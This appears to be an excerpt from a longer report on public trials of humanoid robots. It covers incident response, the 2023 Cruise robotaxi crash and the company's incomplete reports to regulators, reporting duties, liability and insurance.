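On Sunday 25 October 2026, a humanoid robot walked through Brooklyn Bridge Park in New York, sang to children and danced with visitors. Its manufacturer, the Californian company Faraday Future, hopes such robots could eventually work as babysitters, teachers or companions, according to Mint. Diario El Zonda's *Faraday Future prueba un robot humanoide de 89.900 dólares en Brooklyn* reports that the robot is almost 1.8 metres tall and costs 89,900 dollars.

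Hong Rao, the company's chief technology officer, steered the robot with a small remote control while explaining the project to journalists, according to IBTimes UK's *An $89K AI Robot Is Learning to Interact With Humans in NYC*. Many visitors seemed unconcerned, and about a dozen women from Argentina posed for a photograph with it.

Rao said the robot was there to learn how to interact with people and nurture them. A remote-controlled outing can provide useful recordings of how strangers approach a humanoid, but much weaker evidence of how the robot would behave by itself, because Rao was choosing its movements. Moise (2026) points out in *Un robot AI de 89.000 de dolari învață de la oameni* that singing and dancing do not show that a robot can recognise danger or look after a child.

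No injury was reported, but an obvious weakness in the supervision was that Rao was driving the robot, watching the children and talking to the press at the same time. A stop command also cannot keep a humanoid upright once it has lost its balance, so the robot could have fallen on children within about 1.8 metres even if he reacted immediately. The news reports do not mention a barrier, a minimum distance or a second person with a stop control.

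Faraday Future's humanoids have also appeared on a Manhattan street, and the company expects nearly 2,000 deliveries, according to CBS News' *Video shows humanoid AI robot roaming NYC streets* (2026). Customers may copy how the company runs its own demonstrations. At the next one, Rao should handle the interviews while a second employee holds a stop control and watches only the robot and the children.

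## Responding when a released robot causes harm or leaves its area

Even a well-supervised robot may injure someone or leave its area. The operator then has to stop it, help anyone who is hurt, secure the machine and its records, and notify the authorities. After that, the operator decides whether the rest of the fleet can keep working, looks for the cause, and chooses the release stage at which to resume. A mistake early in the response can do more harm than the original accident. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

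### The first minutes

A wheeled robot can usually brake and stay where it is. A walking robot that is upright should kneel or sit before anyone cuts the power, because without power it could fall on the person it has just hit. If it is on the ground and thrashing its limbs, the supervisor should cut the power immediately. A robot with a minor fault may finish crossing a road, but one that has touched a person should not leave the spot until someone has looked around and underneath it.

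The supervisor should call an ambulance without waiting to find out how bad the injury is. A remote supervisor needs the direct number of the emergency services where the robot is, because the usual short number connects to the control room nearest the supervisor, which may be in another state.

Helpers should stay out of the robot's reach until its motors are off. Even then, a raised arm can drop, and brakes that lock without power can keep the robot's hand closed around someone's wrist, so staff should practise releasing the joints manually. To prevent a restart, the person at the scene switches off the main isolator and keeps its key, while remote staff block all commands. If the battery hisses, swells or smokes, everyone should move away and leave it to firefighters. The robot should then stay outdoors, away from buildings, in case the battery ignites later.

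A robot that leaves its area needs an urgent response even if it hasn't hurt anyone. If the independent stop doesn't halt it, the operator should warn whoever controls the nearest danger, such as the police for a road or the signalling centre for a railway, before sending staff to search.

### Securing the evidence

Many recorders overwrite their oldest data, and some data disappear when the power goes off. The robot should therefore save its logs continuously to permanent storage. After an incident, the operator blocks software updates and gives a copy of the logs to someone outside the team. The copy should include the software versions and the messages between remote staff. Without such records the cause may stay unknown, as with the lost radio link on Alauda's aircraft.

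### How a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated the robotaxi in San Francisco. At 9.29 pm on 2 October 2023, the robotaxi was accelerating away from a traffic light beside a human-driven Nissan while a woman crossed the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using two reports commissioned by Cruise, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

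The woman crossed the taxi's lane first. The taxi kept accelerating during the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane, from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Oncoming traffic then forced her to stop in the next lane, where the Nissan hit her at 21.7 miles an hour and threw her towards the taxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

She entered the taxi's lane about 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of it. Braking at that moment would have prevented the collision, according to Exponent, but the software sent the braking command half a second later. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped.

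After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car still or pulled it over out of traffic, depending on the type of impact. It misclassified this frontal impact as a side impact, so the car stopped for only a twentieth of a second before it began to pull over. The taxi dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them. It stopped the car only because her body was making a wheel spin. Otherwise the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

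Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited briefly for them, despite public pressure on robotaxi companies to keep roads clear. This is convincing because moving a car can kill a person trapped beneath it, which is far worse than delaying traffic.

A bystander called the emergency services about two minutes after the crash. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever called them. Cruise first classed the crash as minor and took two hours to raise it to the most serious level. Staff reportedly abandoned the company's written response plan because it involved too much manual work. An operator's plan should therefore be short enough to follow at night, and staff should rehearse it.

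### What Cruise told officials

Cruise's failure to report the dragging began the next morning. At 3.45 am an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and more than 100 employees knew this before the company met any officials. Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), describes how staff relied on a 45-second video to explain the crash. They played it, or tried to, over a poor internet connection for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), but did not mention the dragging.

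That afternoon the video played properly for San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, who noticed the second movement and asked about it. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. Meanwhile, Cruise was showing journalists a video that ended before its car hit the woman. Its managers were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that blamed the taxi and left out the Nissan.

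The police could have impounded the taxi, but according to the report Cruise commissioned, they let the company take it away in exchange for a 14-second video, which did not show the dragging either. Before releasing a machine, investigators should get a complete copy of its data.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 records that Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report one day after the crash and out of an update a week later, although NHTSA asked for "post-crash details" on the form. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video on the day of the first report, but it did not describe the dragging in a report until 3 November.

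The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and coordination. The firm had not interviewed the regulators. Smith (2024) notes that its clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Ten months after the report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This is hard to reconcile with the firm's conclusion, so the commissioned report is more useful for its timeline than for its judgement of motives.

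| Date | Consequence | Failure it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits | Technical and reporting |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise recalls the software of 950 cars | Technical |
| June 2024 | CPUC penalty of $112,500 | Reporting |
| September 2024 | NHTSA penalty of $1.5 million | Reporting |
| November 2024 | Criminal fine of $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement | Reporting |

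All $2.1 million in penalties concerned what Cruise had reported. Cruise first offered the CPUC $75,000. The CPUC asked why Cruise should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full details, and Cruise eventually agreed to pay that total of $112,500, the maximum according to Claims Journal (2024). None of these sums would deter a large company for long. The suspension hurt Cruise much more because it ended the company's driverless service in California. Within two months, Cruise had cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

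### Reporting deadlines

An operator should say the worst known fact aloud and in writing, state what is still uncertain, and correct its account when the known facts change. Legal deadlines differ widely, and some rules do not cover a robot that is not yet on the market.

| Rule | What it covers | Deadline | Does it cover a prototype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk AI | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Only in real-world tests under Article 60 |
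| US federal order on automated vehicles, version of June 2025 | Crashes on public roads | 5 days for the most serious, including any that strikes a pedestrian; monthly for many others | Yes, for cars, but not for pavement robots |
| US workplace rules (OSHA) | Employees' deaths and severe injuries | 8 hours for a death; 24 for a hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | Yes, if it injures an employee |
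| UK workplace rules (RIDDOR) | Deaths and serious injuries connected with work, including to the public | At once, with a written report within 10 days | Yes |
| German accident insurance | Employees unable to work for more than three days | 3 days; at once for a death | Yes, if it injures an employee |
| San Mateo County permit | Harm to a person or animal, or a threat to public safety | 5 business days | Yes, at a business the ordinance covers |
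| Miami-Dade permit (draft) | Injury or property damage | 24 hours | Yes, if it needs a permit |

The AI Act sets maximum periods for reporting, but the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later search for the cause. These duties begin with the high-risk rules, on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products still fully under the Act, which no longer include machinery.

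Suppose the German company's walking robot breaks a pedestrian's arm during its street test in spring 2028. Article 73 does not apply to the robot as machinery, and the accident insurance rule covers only employees. The Machinery Regulation requires a manufacturer to inform the authorities immediately about a dangerous product, but only one it has placed on the market. The company would have to report if the accident revealed a danger in the similar robots it had lent to the warehouse. If the street robot were a separate prototype, the company might have no duty to report the injury to a safety regulator. The road authority can require a report within 24 hours as a condition of its permission.

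### Stopping the fleet and starting again

Cruise kept its other cars on the road after the crash, which its chief executive called an extremely rare event. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) later estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. An event that is very rare for one car can be fairly likely for a fleet. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 10 million miles in about 105 days and 100 million in just under three years.

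Cruise finished that estimate on 26 October and paused all its driverless cars the same day. For three weeks after the crash, it had run them without knowing how soon a similar accident might happen. An operator should stop every robot that the same cause might affect, and restart a robot only after showing that the cause does not affect it. The robots should stop in a safe waiting place, not in the middle of the street.

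Investigators should look for causes beyond broken parts and the person who started the accident. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in the taxi. The software worked as designed, but the design did not account for a person under the car. Investigators should therefore ask what would have prevented or reduced the harm at each moment of the accident. In this case, slowing down for a pedestrian in the lane, braking half a second earlier or staying still after the impact would each have helped.

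The recall fixed only the last of these problems. Cruise said its updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October, but the recall did not change how the car drove before a collision. NHTSA had opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. According to its *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency closed the investigation in January 2025 because of the recall and because Cruise had ceased operations.

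The DMV's conditions for reinstatement were broader. Cruise had to explain the root cause, show how it had tested its changes, and explain why it had not shared complete data at first. Meanwhile, it could test with human drivers, and it installed the update in its supervised cars first. Other operators can copy this return to an earlier release stage. A robot that has hit someone should go back to the closed site, where staff can re-create the accident with dummies, including one lying on the ground. It should then repeat the public trial with an on-site supervisor, but only if someone has found the cause.

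### Powers to stop a robot

Suspending a permit can stop a whole fleet in a day, and the DMV's order took effect immediately. An authority can use this power only where the operator needs a permit, and Macau did not require one for the robot there. In San Mateo County, the operator of a robot that has harmed someone must stop it without waiting for an order.

Police can usually seize a robot on the spot, even a privately owned one, as evidence or to prevent further danger. The seizure doesn't affect other robots of the same model. In Macau, the police returned the robot the same evening.

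An inspection only gathers information unless the inspector can also stop work. A British health and safety inspector can ban an activity immediately if it risks serious injury, and can seize an object that poses an imminent danger. An American OSHA inspector generally has to ask a court for an order if the employer refuses to stop.

A recall is slower, because somebody has to find and correct each machine. Cruise's recall was easy because it or GM owned every car, so there were no customers to notify. A humanoid manufacturer may have sold thousands of robots through dealers and online shops, and some will have new owners. It could send a software update that blocks a dangerous movement, but a robot that never connects to the internet won't receive it. Fines come last, and Cruise's arrived between eight and thirteen months after the crash, so they could only influence how companies behave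 in the future.

### What a public register would need

No government is known to run a general public register of incidents with humanoids. China's national register identifies robots but does not list accidents. In the US, NHTSA publishes crash reports for automated cars, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission publishes consumer complaints about products, which could include home humanoids. The AI Incident Database and the OECD collect incidents mainly from news reports, so they miss incidents until journalists learn of them, which can happen late, as with the kick in Xiangyang, or never.

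Without a register, an operator in one city cannot learn that the same model has already kicked a child in another, a manufacturer may miss a pattern of incidents if customers never contact it, and no one can calculate an injury rate. Even the number of injuries can be disputed. Quinn Emanuel, citing a company blog post, described the October crash as the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles driven by Cruise's cars. NHTSA later counted three collisions that had injured pedestrians, although its figures may cover a different period.

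A register would be much more informative if it included near misses. Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts between its cars and pedestrians, only five of which were collisions. Operators would have to use the same definition of a near miss, because otherwise those that reported most thoroughly would look the most dangerous.

A useful report needs the following fields:

- the robot's model, serial number, and software and AI model versions
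- the time, place, task, speed and release stage
- whether a preset program, an AI model or a person was controlling the robot
- the position of the supervisor, and how long the robot took to stop
- who was hurt or nearly hurt, their approximate age, and the severity of any injury
- every movement the robot made after first touching someone
- the hours that this robot and others running the same software have spent moving near people

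The question about later movements should require a yes-or-no answer. On NHTSA's form, Cruise could describe the incident in its own words, so it was able to leave out the dragging and still submit a report that looked complete. With a yes-or-no question, Cruise would have had to disclose the dragging or give a false answer.

Operators need to report hours of operation regularly, because they have to count them even when nothing goes wrong. NHTSA's settlement required Cruise to report every 90 days on the number of cars, the miles they drove and how they operated in each postcode area, along with significant software updates. A humanoid register could record hours instead of miles. Companies may object that this reveals their business plans to competitors, and hobbyists will rarely keep such records. The register could publish totals by model and region to protect the companies, and manufacturers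 could have robots log their own hours, with the owner's consent, so that at least some private use is counted.

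## Liability and insurance

Incident reports may help to prevent further accidents, but injured people also need compensation for their costs. In an invented case, a university laboratory in Germany tests a 60 kg walking robot on a street in spring 2028. The company that built the prototype lent it to the laboratory, and another firm supplies the navigation software. The laboratory installs an update from that firm without retesting the robot on the closed site, and the update shifts the robot's map by 6 metres. While the on-site supervisor is answering a text message, the robot walks out of its operational area and knocks over a passer-by, who breaks her wrist.

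### Negligence

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. In English and American law, the victim must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it and so caused foreseeable damage. German law requires much the same. The duty is easy to establish here, because anyone who tests a robot on a street can foresee that it may hurt a pedestrian, but breach and causation are harder to prove.

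| Defendant | What the passer-by must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | A careful laboratory would have retested the robot and found the map error | The laboratory holds the test records |
| Manufacturer | It designed the robot carelessly, for example without a second check on its position | Experts must reconstruct the design decisions |
| Software supplier | It tested the update carelessly, and the error caused the accident | Another fault may have moved the robot |
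| Supervisor | A careful supervisor would have been watching and could have stopped the robot in time | Only the logs show when it crossed the boundary |

To decide what care was reasonable, courts weigh the danger against the cost of avoiding it. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947. A defendant is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm. Suppose the retest would have cost 2,000 euros and reduced the chance of an injury during the trial from 5 to 1 per cent, and an injury costs 100,000 euros on average. The retest would have saved an expected 4,000 euros, so the laboratory was negligent to skip it. Courts rarely do the sum, and nobody knows P precisely for a new robot, but the comparison explains why the claim against the laboratory is the strongest.

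English and American employers are also liable for their employees' negligence at work, so a victim can be compensated even if the supervisor cannot pay. A German employer can avoid this form of liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully. It could hardly prove this if it had never checked whether supervisors used their phones.

Courts sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself. An English court did so in 1863 after a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, because barrels seldom fall that way unless someone is careless. A court could draw the same inference from a robot found outside its permitted area. But the inference is strongest when one defendant controlled the object, and here each of the four potential defendants can blame another. Hill Dickinson's *Humanoid robots and the law* (2026) predicts that contracts dividing responsibility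 between developers, integrators and users will become more important. Such a contract determines which company ultimately bears the loss, but it does not bind an injured passer-by.

### Strict liability for things that escape

Strict liability makes someone pay for harm without proof of carelessness. The classic English case is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner's contractors built a reservoir above disused mine shafts. Water burst through the shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable although he had not been careless himself. Under the rule, anyone who brings onto their land something likely to cause harm if it escapes is liable for the harm when it does, provided that the use of the land is "non-natural".

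In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), a council's water pipe leaked and washed away the ground supporting a gas main. The House of Lords narrowed the rule to exceptionally dangerous things and extraordinary uses of land, and found that an ordinary water supply was neither. The judges also treated the rule as a protection for land, so nobody can use it to claim for bodily injury.

The rule would therefore not cover a broken wrist, even if the accident had happened in England. The robot also started from a public street, not from the laboratory's land. Gaak, which escaped from a building, fits the rule better, but the rule would apply only if the robot had been exceptionally dangerous and had damaged a neighbour's property.

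Most American states have a broader rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and it covers personal injury. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, requires that the activity create a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common use. Street trials of walking robots are still uncommon, but low speeds and an attentive supervisor remove much of the risk, so a court would probably reject a claim under this rule.

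There is still a good argument for strict liability. Under negligence law, a laboratory that takes every reasonable precaution pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to limit its trials to 1,000 hours instead of 10,000. The economist Steven Shavell made this general point about risky activities in 1980. Passers-by also gain little from a trial and pose no similar danger to the laboratory. But strict liability could deter small laboratories from collecting evidence that everyone needs, and it would treat a slow 5 kg robot like a 91 kg humanoid. An energy threshold, like the 80 joules that British accident investigators proposed for drones, would solve only the second problem.

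### Robots as animals

Animals, like robots, move by themselves, and the law has long had rules on who pays when they hurt someone. In American law, the keeper of a wild animal such as a tiger is strictly liable even if the cage was sound. The keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable only after learning that it is unusually dangerous, although many states make dog owners pay for a first bite. In Germany, the keeper of a pet is strictly liable, while the keeper of a working animal can avoid liability by proving they took care.

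In *Liability in Robotics* (2010), Kelley, Schaerer and colleagues proposed treating robots like domesticated animals. Duffy and Hopkins, in *Sit, Stay, Drive* (2013), applied the strict liability of dog owners to self-driving cars. The comparison fits in one important way, because a keeper cannot predict every movement of a dog or a robot but can decide where to take it and whether to restrain it.

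However, a robot, unlike a dog, has a manufacturer, which has less reason to make the robot safer if the keeper always pays. A keeper can learn a dog's temperament over years, but a software update can make past experience with a robot worthless. The first time a robot harms someone should count as a warning to everyone who runs the same software. A robot that someone is steering is more like a car than a dog.

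The analogy suits a prototype better than a mass-produced robot, because the laboratory chose to bring an unfamiliar machine among strangers. The German rule for working animals would be a reasonable compromise. The laboratory would have to prove that it had taken care, which would be difficult after skipping the retest. German courts do not extend strict liability by analogy, though, so parliament would have to pass such a rule.

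### The new Product Liability Directive

EU product liability law requires the victim to prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

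The directive expressly treats software and AI as products and extends liability to importers and distributors, as CMS's *Physical AI* explains. Under its 1985 predecessor, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect arose after it had supplied the product. That defence now fails if the defect comes from software or an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The defence would therefore fail for the faulty map even if the original software had been sound.

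A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut each presumption. If a robot walks beyond its boundary and into a pedestrian, that is arguably an obvious malfunction, so the pedestrian might not need an expert to find the software fault.

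Manufacturers can also defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control. Member states may restrict this defence. It may protect AI manufacturers less than its wording suggests, because the High Court in London read the 1985 version narrowly in 2001, in a case about blood infected with hepatitis C. The producers knew of the risk, so they could not rely on the defence even though no test could identify the infected bags. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer that knows walking robots can fall could not use the defence by arguing that the defect behind a particular fall was undiscoverable.

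### Whether the directive covers a prototype

A manufacturer is not liable under the directive if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Under the European Commission's guide to EU product rules, a company that hands over a pre-production unit for testing has not placed it on the market. The loan to the laboratory therefore probably differs from the loan to the warehouse, where the robot did real work for a customer.

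Under the directive, the first use of a product counts as putting it into service only if it is part of a commercial activity, paid or unpaid. The passer-by could argue that the trial was commercial because the company plans to sell the robot. She could also cite a 2001 EU Court of Justice judgment under the old directive, which held a hospital service liable for a fluid that it had made and used but not sold. The company could reply that a university was conducting research on an unfinished machine. The directive does not mention prototypes, so a court would have to decide.

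Her best claim may be against the software supplier. If that firm already sells the navigation software, the software is a product on the market, whatever the robot's legal status. If the firm wrote it only for this prototype, it can use the same argument as the manufacturer.

The United States has a similar gap. Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home* describes the three usual product claims, for defects in design, manufacture and warnings, and says that identifying the responsible supplier may take forensic engineering. But strict product liability generally applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, so someone injured by an unsold prototype may have to prove negligence.

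EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The German government approved a bill in December 2025, and at the end of June 2026 CMS still described German transposition as due by the deadline. If a country is late, a victim cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. The UK does not have to adopt the directive, and its Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the old version. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove.

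### The Cologne case

A robot may also be used to commit a crime. According to CBS News' *Robot allegedly used to grope teen girl seized by German police*, a humanoid robot approached a 16-year-old girl from behind on a nightlife street in Cologne on 10 October 2026. Police allege that it touched her buttocks and made thrusting movements while its 16-year-old owner and a 19-year-old companion livestreamed the scene. Officers seized the robot and two phones.

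The allegations are unproven. The owner says the robot was avoiding a man and walked into the girl, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Köln*. No one had been charged by mid-October, and *O caso do robot agressor* (Chan, 2026) still described the two as suspects on 12 November. Ralf Beck, an automation expert at Düsseldorf's university of applied sciences, told Freund in *Roboter belästigt Minderjährige* that an owner can teach such a robot movements, but someone normally has to trigger them with an app or remote control. The phones and the robot's records may therefore settle the dispute.

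Under section 184i of the German Criminal Code, sexual harassment requires physical contact. Germany's Federal Court of Justice explained in 2021 that the offender's own body must in principle touch the victim's, according to SBS News' *로봇이 성추행하고 SNS 생중계"…독일을 발칵 뒤집은 사건*. The lawyer Nicole Mutschke concludes that contact through a robot is not enough. Her colleague Arndt Kempgens sees no difference between a hand and a robot used as an extended arm. Frauke Rostalski, who teaches criminal law in Cologne, also believes that touching someone with a tool, whether a stick or a robot, counts as physical contact.

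Contact need not be skin to skin. In a ruling of 9 March 2021, reproduced by Omnilex (2021), the same court found sufficient contact where an offender grabbed and pulled down the victims' trousers and underwear. But that offender touched clothes the victims were wearing, whereas someone with a remote control can stand several metres away. The German constitution also forbids courts from extending a criminal offence by analogy, so Rostalski's reading has to fit the existing wording.

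Police are investigating a sexual insult under section 185, which requires no touching. According to Heute's *Roboter wegen sexueller Belästigung "festgenommen"*, they have not explained why they chose that offence. Rostalski thinks the conduct could be both insult and sexual harassment. She told Süddeutsche Zeitung that if the robot acted by itself, its user might still be negligent, because people have to expect AI to do unforeseen things. However, German law punishes both offences only when they are intentional, so negligence would not be enough to convict the user of either.

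Negligent bodily injury is a crime in Germany, and prosecutors could consider charging the distracted supervisor in the hypothetical robot trial. After the Tempe crash, American prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. A supervisor may therefore face prosecution even when the employer designed the system badly.

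### The idea of a robot as a legal person

Chan argues that accusing a robot is legally pointless because it has no legal personality. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider, in the long run, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018. The Commission never proposed the idea, and Parliament dropped it in 2020.

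The main objection to making a robot a legal person is that it owns nothing. An injured passer-by could win her case against the robot and receive no money, while the companies behind it escaped liability. Supporters point out that a business can also be a legal person, and suggest giving each robot an insurance fund. But a person or company would have to pay into that fund, and a legislature can require them to buy insurance without making the robot a legal person.

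### Why permits require insurance

A court judgment is worth little if the operator is bankrupt. A start-up with one prototype and no savings also has less reason to be careful, since it cannot lose more than it owns. Compulsory insurance provides money for compensation, and it encourages care if the insurer charges careless operators more. Lawmakers attach it to permits because an authority can check the certificate before the robot goes out and withdraw permission if the cover lapses. A private owner who needs no permit avoids this check. In the United States, 38 states have rules on liability cover for driverless vehicles, with minimums from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile*.

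### Pricing a risk with few data

Insurers base a premium mainly on the expected number of accidents multiplied by their average cost. Suppose a robot has worked for 3,000 hours without an injury, and an injury costs 20,000 euros. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as one injury per 1,000 hours, which would make the expected cost 20 euros an hour. If the true rate is one per 20,000 hours, the expected cost is 1 euro an hour. The insurer cannot tell from the record which figure is closer to the true cost.

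Actuaries deal with this by combining the robot's own record with experience from similar machines. The weight given to its own record is

Z = n/(n + k)

where n is the number of hours observed and k reflects how much machines in the group differ and how erratic their losses are. If k is an assumed 27,000 hours, the robot's 3,000 hours receive a weight of 10 per cent and the other machines' experience 90 per cent. The choice of comparison group then largely determines the price, and a factory arm is a doubtful comparison for a robot that dances among children.

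Some insurers seem to base their robot premiums on those for industrial machinery. Tokio Marine & Nichido, a Japanese insurer, announced a policy for wheeled, four-legged and humanoid robots, due to launch in November 2026, with premiums about 20 per cent above those for conventional industrial equipment. The policy covers repairs, injuries to others, damage to their property, and replacement workers or robots. PYMNTS also reports that the Chinese insurer CPIC sells humanoid cover by the day, week or month. Short policies suit people who rent a humanoid for one event, and they limit how long the insurer is committed to a price that may be wrong.

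### Humanoid policies in 2026

Tokio Marine HCC International and the broker Adrian Flux launched a British insurance policy for household humanoids on 29 October. It covers theft of the robot, accidental damage to it and injuries to visitors, according to Blu Radio's *Lanzan seguro para robots domésticos que cubre daños en casa*. It pays up to £5,000 for some kinds of sudden damage to the home, and can also pay for someone to recover or safely deactivate a robot that has gone out of control. The broker prices each policy individually. Capping household damage is a sensible way to limit an uncertain loss because the owner can choose to bear the rest, whereas a cap on injuries would pass the loss to someone who hadn't made that choice.

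Other insurers have disclosed less about what they would pay a victim. In Romania, Asirom insured a Unitree H2 humanoid and a four-legged robot, together worth more than 140,000 euros. Digi24's *Un robot umanoid și un „câine-robot” au fost asigurați pentru prima dată* reports that neither the premium nor the risks covered are public. In Hong Kong, Zurich adapts its cover to how customers use a robot. Its partner YAS (2026) lists repair costs and the deductibles of other policies as the main benefits. These protect the customer more directly than a passer-by.

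QuikBot, a delivery robot company in Singapore, has gone further and ties cover to each action that its software records, such as entering a building. Its chief executive told Computer Weekly (*QuikBot and EFGH bring real-time insurance to physical AI*) that this could cut the time to settle a claim from days to minutes, because both sides would use the same record. The injured person would still depend on the operator's record. Insurers have good reason to demand an independent copy, given that Cruise failed to mention the dragging.

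Before a trial, the laboratory should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers prototypes, software updates and injuries outside the permitted area. A policy that pays only while the robot is inside that area would not cover a wrist broken outside it.
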